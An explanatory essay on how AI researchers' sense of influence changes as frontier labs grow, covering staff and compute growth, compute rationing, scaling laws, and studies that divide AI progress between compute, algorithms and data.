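# How AI researchers see their own influence as labs grow large and depend on computing power

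## What changes for a researcher when an AI lab grows large?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) was once the work of small groups, many of them in universities. A few companies with thousands of employees each now build the most capable systems, and computing power has become one of their largest costs. Researchers disagree about how much any one of them can still affect how safe AI is, who controls it, and what it does to everyone else. Their answers matter in practice because a researcher who thinks their work makes no difference has little reason to object to a bad decision, or to choose a project for the good it might do.

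### Models, compute and frontier labs

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. In the stage called pretraining, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. In a later stage, post-training, developers use examples and rewards to get the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

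Training, testing and running AI systems takes a vast amount of arithmetic, mostly done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for video games. Researchers call this computing power "compute". Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The word "lab" is slightly flattering, because they are businesses with profit motives, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out.

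*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) traces the demand for compute to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Graduate students trained AlexNet on GPUs and beat models that had used tens of thousands of ordinary processors. They also predicted that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve their results. Researchers later measured how predictably a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern known as scaling laws, and companies spent accordingly. Yet AlexNet had been a way for a few people with a few chips to compete with an industrial setup.

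### How much the labs have grown

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 before the end of the year, and OpenAI grew from 375 in February of that year to 770, as Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. At those sizes, a researcher could still hope to know most colleagues by sight. By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 people, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cited the company's registration filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), who relayed a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) that Google DeepMind grew from 1,917 people in 2023 to 4,013 in March 2026.

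These figures count all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so they overstate how crowded the research itself has become. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* is an article in Interconnects, a newsletter whose author has worked on training models at the research institute Ai2. Drawing on off-the-record talks with lab leaders, it reports that the core teams in the most effective organisations stay small as the company grows, and that most employees work on something other than modelling research.

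Author lists have lengthened too. OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT model had four authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Part of the difference is custom, since a company can choose to credit people generously, but outsiders can hardly tell from such a long list who did what.

Hardware has grown faster than staff. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, while headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic has risen two- to threefold a year since 2023, by the numbers above. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the chip capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, the standard unit, by January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global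 AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running those chips takes more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel, according to EconoTimes. The compute figure presumably includes the cost of answering customers' requests as well as research.

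### One model, many hands

According to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of GPUs less than a decade ago, while training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000. A researcher who needs only a handful of chips can train a model to test an idea and publish the result without asking many people, but nobody gets 100,000 chips that way. A large lab builds one flagship model at a time, or a small family of them, and the researcher's job is to improve some part of it.

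Google deliberately merged several teams, which had been building overlapping models with separate resources, into a single effort with access to far more compute. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, described the merger on a podcast, according to The Times of India's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. This was a sensible use of chips, but people who once had their own model now work on part of someone else's.

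Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2 whose makers published the details, shows how a researcher's contribution gets into a model. It had a little over 20 authors, ran from July to November 2024, and kept between 100 and 600 GPUs busy throughout. Interconnects describes how the team used them. At least 80% of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), where a test on 8 or 32 chips finished in under a day. About 19% used a model with 70 billion parameters and took two or three days. Only a few used the full 405 billion, on 256 chips for several days each. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model in all. An idea therefore had to do well on the small model before the team used much compute on it, and most ideas were never tested on a larger one.

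Getting an improvement into the final model is much harder at a frontier lab, where pretraining happens in a few very large runs a year and anyone who misses one has to wait for the next. A small group makes the final decisions on the model's design and data, and according to the newsletter Interconnects, this group seems impossible to enlarge. Teams that gather data, write tests or integrate components can expand easily. So a lab that doubles its research staff gets roughly twice as many proposals but can use only about the same number as before. Interconnects also lists it as a failure when managers force individual contributions into the final product to keep people happy. Avoiding this is sound advice for making a good model, but if a lab follows it consistently, a lot of competent work won't be used in the product.

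Roles narrow for the same reason. One team may handle post-training algorithms while another works on the model's character and a third on reasoning. A narrow role can still be important. Work on data is unglamorous, but Interconnects rates it as often the most impactful work.

### Who gets the chips

Researchers at a large lab need an allocation of compute before they can test an idea. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company has been short of compute for many years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they get. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said. Brockman has a commercial interest in the idea that the world needs more chips, so his account should be discounted somewhat, but people with no such interest describe the same scarcity.

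The best-documented case is that of Superalignment, a safety research team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that allocation and got far less compute, through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A researcher with a private hunch has a much weaker claim to compute than a team with a public promise from the company. Quarterly reassessment also means that a project that needs a year has to keep its compute through several reviews before it has results to show.

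An executive who turns down a request for chips may be rationing a supply that another company controls. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use.

When a lab rations computing power, work that serves its flagship product tends to do well and exploratory work tends to suffer. Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and that there was still room for research with no obvious product in it. He suspected that staying insulated would be harder now. A person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions said in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that original "blue-sky" research there is tough and that life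 outside the central teams becomes increasingly political. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputes this. Both could be right, since Chen is better placed to know the overall budget and the anonymous source may know better how it feels to go without computing power.

Publishing has become more restricted, as has access to compute. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said this review shaped which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on a result the company may not let them publish. Employees' access to the company's own models also varies, and some report having little more than academics do.

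Decisions also move further from researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Sundar Pichai, who runs the whole of Google. In another Fortune (2026) article, a former employee complained that in the years before that, Hassabis was rarely seen in the part of the London office where people worked on Gemini, and was "known but not seen". This is one person's complaint about a man with many other duties, but someone at a company of 85 would have had no reason to make it.

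Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the pursuit of scale puts decisions about AI in a few hands and leaves everyone else with less say over the direction of research. They had universities and small companies in mind, but the accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that researchers inside the large labs also have less say, except those at the very top, whose leverage Semafor compares to that of star athletes.

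### Share, marginal effect and counterfactual impact

Researchers can use "impact" to mean several quantities that don't always change together. One is a person's share, which is their contribution as a fraction of everything the organisation produces. If *n* researchers contribute equally, each has a share of 1/*n*. If all Anthropic staff contributed equally, each person's share would have been about 1.2% at the start of 2023 and about 0.02% in September 2026.

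A researcher's marginal effect is the change in a lab's total output when that researcher joins or leaves and everyone else carries on as before. If *V*(*n*) is what the lab produces with *n* researchers, the marginal effect is *V*(*n*) − *V*(*n* − 1). Where researchers compete for a fixed number of chips, an extra person takes some of them from colleagues, so the marginal effect can be well below an equal share of the output. It can be far above an equal share if the researcher finds a method that makes every training run cheaper.

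Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a person's work and what would have happened without it. Without that person, a manager might hire another candidate, a colleague might have the same idea later, or a competitor might publish it. The more readily someone else would do the same work, the more replaceable the person is and the smaller their counterfactual impact. The impact can also be negative if the work contributes to harm.

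Suppose an engineer, one of 1,000 people working on a model, notices that a faulty filter is about to ruin a $100 million training run. Her share of the project is about a thousandth. If nobody else was going to check the filter, her marginal effect is saving the whole run. But if anyone competent in her job would have caught the fault a day later, her counterfactual impact is saving one day of computing.

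A researcher's share of the lab is the easiest of these to calculate but probably the worst guide to the others, because a small share of a lab that has grown enormously can amount to more than the old, larger share. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes, even as each employee became a smaller fraction of the company. Revenue is a crude proxy for influence over AI, though, and an average doesn't measure what one more person adds.

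A researcher's sense of impact is how much they feel that their own work affects how AI turns out. It plausibly depends on things they can see, such as their own idea running on real hardware or their name near the front of a paper's author list. These become rarer as a lab grows, whether or not the researcher's actual effect has shrunk. The feeling can also be too strong, as when someone at a ten-person company feels indispensable to a product that nobody ends up using.

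### Two discouraging beliefs

Researchers can conclude that there is no point in trying for two different reasons. One is belief in insignificance, the view that their own contribution is too small to matter. The other is belief in inevitability, the view that AI will take the same course whatever they or their colleagues do. These categories are a convenient way to sort what researchers say, but they aren't based on an established theory, and many people mix the two.

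Researchers can doubt their own influence on a lab without doubting the lab's influence on the world, and the reverse is also possible. A junior engineer may think that her lab's decisions will shape the century but that her own test results make little difference to the lab. A senior researcher may know that the lab's flagship model would be noticeably worse without his method, yet doubt that the lab's work changes anything because he expects a rival to release something just as good within months.

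The distinction affects what each of them might do. The engineer has a reason to organize with colleagues, because a thousand negligible contributions may together determine a decision. Organizing would not solve the senior researcher's problem, since he thinks the outcome would be the same even if the whole company stopped work. Evidence that would change her mind may not change his, because she needs to learn how much one person can alter a lab's output, while he needs to learn whether labs that choose differently get different results.

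The growth of compute seems to support the beliefs that any one researcher's idea counts for little and that any company with enough chips will reach about the same results. Both follow if a model's quality depends mainly on the number of chips used to build it.

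## Does computing power decide how good AI systems become?

The best-known argument that computing power decides how good AI systems become is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation work best in the end, "by a large margin". He thinks this is because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a typical project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of it, so the obvious way to improve the program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. A few years later, much more computation is available, and a simple method that can use all of it outperforms the one built on human knowledge.

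Sutton's clearest example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Those researchers "were not good losers", Sutton writes, and complained that brute force wasn't how people played. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

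Sutton also argues that researchers keep making this mistake because building in their own knowledge always helps in the short term and is "personally satisfying to the researcher", though the gains level off and the knowledge eventually gets in the way. If he is right, researchers can feel most influential when doing the work that is least likely to last. For example, someone who spends three years encoding chess strategy can see their own thinking in every move the program makes, even if faster computers later make the program obsolete.

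Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is less discouraging for researchers than people often make it sound. People invented search and learning, and Sutton advises looking for more methods that keep improving as computation grows. He also chose his examples knowing how they turned out, and he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed.

### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the effect of compute. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and measured each model's loss, a score for its errors in predicting the next token. If a model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token was −ln *p*, and the researchers averaged this over a large body of text. Loss fell smoothly as compute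 rose, following a simple formula:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)ᵃ

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute used in training, *C*₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary, and *a* is about 0.05. If a lab uses ten times as much compute, the loss is multiplied by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, so it falls by 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. After the tenfold increase, its loss is about 2.67 and the probability is about 7%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute.

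The formula applies when the lab has enough data and picks the best model size for its budget. Under those conditions, the model's design mattered surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss barely changed. Researchers whose job was to choose that ratio could reasonably have found this discouraging.

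According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI later used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. Its researchers fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after the main run began. This is probably the most impressive evidence for the view that compute decides how good a model becomes. If a company can calculate the result before it finishes training the model, the people on the project seem to have little left to influence.

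But the forecast worked because people had made the training process predictable. The GPT-4 project focused heavily on building software and optimisation methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale, since tuning a run of that size by trial and error was impractical. A scaling curve describes what happens when training goes well, so it doesn't show the contribution of the engineer in the earlier example, who keeps the lab on its curve by catching a faulty filter.

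The simple formula also has a technical flaw. It lets the loss fall towards zero, which can't happen because no model can predict perfectly what a person will write next. Researchers therefore often add a floor:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *B* × *C*⁻ᵃ

*L*∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and *B* is another constant. Leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). Nearly all the studies surveyed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) put the exponent near 0.05 when they ignore the floor. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included a floor and got 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. Exponents also differ between training set-ups, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as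 a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

Even with the better exponent, improving AI systems through scaling takes large increases in compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would count it as a failure if each visible improvement needed 70 times the resources. This gives labs a strong reason to want ideas that get the same result with less compute.

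### The "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar view in 2017, two years before Sutton, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Its claim was that cleverness and new techniques don't "matter very much" and that only a few things do. Amodei recalled seven. The first four are raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, and the length of training. The fifth is a goal that the model can keep getting better at, such as predicting text or solving problems. The last two are ways of keeping the arithmetic stable so that a very large run doesn't break down.

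Amodei said he still held the hypothesis and had seen little that conflicted with it. He thinks it also covers reinforcement learning, which labs now use heavily after pretraining. Companies have found that a model's score on mathematics contests rises by a steady amount each time they multiply the length of this training by the same factor, and Amodei said Anthropic saw the same pattern on many other tasks. Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the one for pretraining, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

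Amodei has been right about scaling for a long time, and he committed to the idea before there was much money in it. But only one of the seven items on his list is compute, so the list is a poor basis for concluding that researchers don't matter. Somebody has to find good data, choose the training goal and keep the run stable, and many people at a frontier lab do this work. His hypothesis does count against the hope that an ingenious new design will make scale unnecessary.

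James Betker argued more bluntly that clever designs matter little. After almost a year of training image and text generators at OpenAI, he wrote in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that nearly every sufficiently large model trained for long enough on the same data "converges to the same point". Different kinds of image generator produced the same images. He concluded that when people talk about ChatGPT or Claude, they are really talking about a dataset, and that everything else is a means of delivering compute to it.

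This was one engineer's impression in a short blog post without measurements, but a later experiment supports part of it. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models, across different designs and training set-ups, to see how well a model's loss on its training data predicts its loss on other tests. The choice of pretraining data affected that relationship most. LLaMA and Mamba, which process text in very different ways, followed nearly identical curves when trained on the same data with the same method of splitting text into tokens. The experiment didn't test whether the two designs needed equal compute to reach the same loss, which matters a great deal to labs because they pay for the chips.

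Betker's post suggests that rival teams working from the same data would build much the same model, and it is often read as support for inevitability. But labs don't all have the same data. If the dataset determines the model, the people who choose the data have a good deal of influence over the result, and two labs with equal numbers of chips can end up with different models.

### Dividing the credit among 809 models

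In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated how a language model's test score depended on its training compute, its release date and its developer. Their method is similar to the standard one economists use to divide growth between its inputs. They collected training and test data for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

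If later models beat earlier ones that used the same compute, the whole field has probably learned better methods. If one company's models regularly beat others of the same age that used the same compute, that company has a "secret sauce", which might be better data, better engineering or a larger model to learn from. Any remaining difference in performance is specific to the individual model.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in score, and a remainder specific to individual models made up 47%. But at the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues broke down the change from Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first part of the period they studied, to GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last part. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. The table gives each factor's contribution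 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest capable model: Flan UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
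| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute more than accounts for the rise in the best score. GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its compute, judging by OpenAI's other models, which explains the negative entry. Among small models, the score rose slightly even though compute fell about fiftyfold, because methods improved. So a researcher who wanted their work to make a measurable difference had better odds with small models than with the flagship.

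The discouraging argument rests on the 2.9 figure. In the regression, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or 3.7 factors of ten, and 3.7 × 0.79 is 2.9. The regression attributes most of the improvement to compute mainly because compute grew so much more than anything else did.

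That describes the past fairly well, but it is little help in predicting how two rivals with similar resources will compare. By the same regression, a lab with twice its competitor's compute gains only about 0.24, which raises a score from 50% to 56%. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match those at the 90th. That much extra compute is worth nearly 1.3, which would raise a score from 50% to 78%. Not all of this difference comes from good research, because it also includes luck, specialisation for particular subjects and errors in the compute figures. Even so, labs within a factor of two of each other in compute can get very different results.

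Differences between companies were also large. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as efficiently. The Microsoft figure is probably too high, because a small model can learn from text that a larger one has written, and researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute already used to train the larger model.

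The study has some other weaknesses. OpenAI and other companies don't publish how much compute their largest models used, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's estimates. They repeated the analysis without these estimates and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier. More seriously, they left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for that step. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor. The frontier has since moved to reasoning models, so the 80–90% figure applies to an earlier period.

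### Good ideas that need big computers

Researchers long measured progress in algorithms by assuming that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute, as it would if compute and ideas were independent. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a wide interval of 2 to 22 months. Over the whole period this amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold, which appears to be a major achievement by thousands of researchers.

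In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train AI models. They replaced the components of a small modern model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but in a direct comparison the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the pre-2017 design.

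That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team looked at what happened as models grew. They compared the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time, with its successor, the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is now used in nearly all large language models. At a relatively high loss, which small models can reach, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At a lower loss, it was 29 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute available in 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352.

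The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction brought a 3.7-fold benefit by 2023, assuming that labs had really followed the old advice. The mistake was in the same paper that had made individual design choices look unimportant, and the researchers who found it may have contributed as much as several large data centres.

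Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they included came to a factor of 2.6. This is discouraging for the typical researcher, because most improvements turn out to be small and partly redundant. It also weakens the idea that compute alone drives progress, since a lab that had kept building LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more chips to keep up.

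*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models of how AI capability depends on algorithms and computing power. In the conventional model, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. The alternative, an extreme case, is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the lab doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising *T* to 100 instead lifts capability to 10,000. Once *T* exceeds *A*, extra compute adds less because the algorithms become the limit.

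The same paper offers another explanation of Gundlach's result. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so their researchers may have looked for methods that would work well with more compute. If chips had been scarce, the same people might have found methods that work well with less compute. The historical record can't settle this, because it doesn't show what researchers would have found over the last decade with a fixed supply of GPUs.

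The size of the estimates may also be unreliable. The largest models in Gundlach's experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the team extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. Epoch AI was reviewing an earlier version of the paper, which put the total gain above 20,000-fold with somewhat more compute. An estimate that changes this much is weak evidence for the exact size of the gain, but the finding that transformers' advantage grows with compute seems much more reliable.

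### How much of it was data?

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later, used about the same amount of training compute. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b does far better on a standard exam. Compute can't explain the difference, and the basic design of language models hasn't changed enough to be an obvious explanation either.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks the quality of AI systems depends mostly on data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that much of what people call progress in algorithms came from better training text, though he sees signs that new algorithms are starting to contribute more. Labs used to train on nearly anything they could copy from the web. They now filter that text heavily, add text generated by other models and buy specialised material from outside firms.

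In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how better data and better recipes for building models affected training efficiency. They trained models on different combinations of publicly known recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, so a 2019 recipe could be trained on 2025 data, and vice versa. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were largely independent, so a good dataset helped an old recipe about as much as a new one.

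Patel and Han warn against reading this as proof that work on model design was a waste of time. They think its main value was making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and the chips spend too long waiting for each other. Much of the research on model design removed these obstacles, but experiments on small models can't detect the benefit because these problems don't arise in small models. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which can learn from messier text. Their largest runs used a tiny fraction of the compute behind a frontier model, so the ratio of 12 to 3.7 may be quite different at that scale.

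How fast these improvements add up is still very uncertain. The published estimates that Epoch AI reviews run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's author's best guess is that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. If that is right, better methods have recently contributed more to AI progress than the growth in frontier training compute, which has been fivefold a year. The results of Mertens and colleagues imply slower progress, roughly three- to fourfold a year for methods shared across the field.

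### Back to the age of research?

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, and that companies then spent about five years scaling what already worked. He said scaling appealed to them because it was a low-risk way to spend money. A company that buys more chips and data knows roughly what it will get, while one that hires researchers to come up with something doesn't.

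He thought this period was ending. He expected pretraining to run out of data, and he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would improve models without transforming them. Models still learned far less from each example than people do. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said. Because everyone had copied the same recipe, there were now "more companies than ideas".

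Sutskever's historical examples show that small groups could discover important ideas without large computers, whether or not the forecast is right. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckoned would be about two of today's. Large computers then made these ideas valuable. He added that building the very best system does take much more compute, and that compute becomes one of the main differences between labs when they all use the same approach.

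In reply, Patel made the good point that many ideas, including the transformer, look promising on a few GPUs, and that people only learned the transformer was special by testing it at larger and larger scale. A lab with 50 promising ideas and little compute may not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Gundlach's results support this, since an idea whose advantage grows with compute can look ordinary in a small test. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute for research because rivals use much of theirs to serve customers. He had raised $3 billion on that theory, so he has about as much incentive to believe it as Amodei has to believe the opposite.

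Some headlines made Sutskever sound more pessimistic about scaling than he was. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Three months after the Sutskever interview, Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still producing gains. Both agree that more compute makes models better, but they disagree about whether it will supply what is missing.

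Varoquaux and colleagues complain more broadly that the field has confused winning general benchmarks with being useful. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees give better predictions than neural networks and run much faster. Studies of epilepsy prediction found no advantage for deep learning over logistic regression, a statistical technique that runs on any laptop. Varoquaux's team also describes a robot that can serve food and do other household tasks using a 2016 vision model with 11 million parameters. A shortage of GPUs may therefore not be much of an obstacle for a researcher who wants to help patients or schools.

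These are good examples of where scale isn't needed, but we can't learn much from them about the general-purpose models that frontier labs sell. Sara Hooker, another AI researcher, has examples closer to that market. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms the older, 180-billion-parameter Falcon, according to an account of her work in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. The comparison shows that a larger model isn't always better. It is weaker evidence about compute, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, and developers can train a small model on a lot of text.

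### From a model's score to a researcher's influence

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that computing power decides how good AI systems become. A lab with a hundredth of its rivals' computing power will almost certainly not build the most capable general model, however talented its staff are. But data and methods can make a large difference between labs with similar resources. None of these studies establishes how much individual researchers matter.

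Mertens and colleagues have no data on researchers, so they can attribute a gain to Microsoft but can't tell whether it came from 500 people or five. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) does count human intellectual work as an input alongside hardware. It finds that the growth of computing power is the dominant factor and that human work also contributes. That result is for the field as a whole, and how much one extra researcher adds when a lab's compute grows would have to be calculated separately.

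How much compute companies buy also depends partly on research. Kaplan and colleagues, a team of ten, published curves showing that language models improved predictably with more compute, which gave executives a reason to believe that spending more would produce better models. In a regression, every model that a company later built with a bigger budget counts as evidence for compute and against ideas, even though an idea helped persuade the company to raise the budget.

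The larger gap is between capability and the other things people care about. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and MMLU-Pro measures how well it answers exam questions. Two models with the same scores can still differ in whether they deceive their users, whether they will help someone build a weapon, and who is allowed to use them. Gundlach and colleagues note that teaching a model to follow instructions, or training it to follow a written set of principles, makes it more useful without making pretraining more efficient, so their accounting leaves out the contributions of the people who developed those methods. It would also leave out the work of a researcher who found a way to stop a model from lying to its users, unless the method also saved compute.

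## Is one researcher's work too small to matter?

Compute at AI labs has been growing, usually faster than staff, so a good idea now gets used on far more chips than it once did. Researchers who think their work is too small to matter are usually counting only people. They are right that one researcher among 1,000 is a thousandth of the staff, and that her share will shrink if the lab hires 300 more people next year.

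### A smaller share and a larger effect

Economists often describe how a firm turns its inputs into output with a formula called the Cobb–Douglas production function. For a lab's research, it looks like this:

*Y* = *C*ᵃ × *R*¹⁻ᵃ

*Y* is the lab's research output, *C* is the compute it uses for research, and *R* is the number of researchers, all equally good. The exponent *a* sets how much output depends on compute. If *a* is 0.7, 1% more compute raises output by about 0.7%, and 1% more researchers raise it by about 0.3%.

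Suppose that compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and staff 1.3-fold. Each researcher's share is 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of researchers, so it falls by 23% (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77) regardless of the growth in compute.

To get the marginal effect, hold the number of chips fixed and differentiate the formula with respect to *R*:

marginal effect = (1 − *a*) × (*C*/*R*)ᵃ

The marginal effect depends only on compute per researcher, not on the size of the lab. Compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2.5/1.3, or 1.92, and 1.92 to the power 0.7 is 1.58. So the marginal effect rises by 58% in the same year that the share falls by 23%.

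For example, a lab with 1,000 researchers and 1,000 units of compute produces 1,000 units of research, and one more researcher would add 0.3. A year later, the lab has 1,300 researchers and 2,500 units of compute. It now produces about 2,055 units of research, and one more researcher would add 0.47. An extra researcher adds more in the second year because an idea takes the same work to invent however many chips it runs on. A method that makes training 1% cheaper saves $1 million on a $100 million run and $2.5 million on a $250 million run.

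An exponent of 0.7 is a reasonable guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a lab gets as much research as it can for its money, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the research budget. Otherwise, the lab could get more research by moving a dollar from one input to the other. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put compute at about 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai (both Chinese developers), and at least 59% at Anthropic. With exponents in that range, the marginal effect rises by 47% to 63%.

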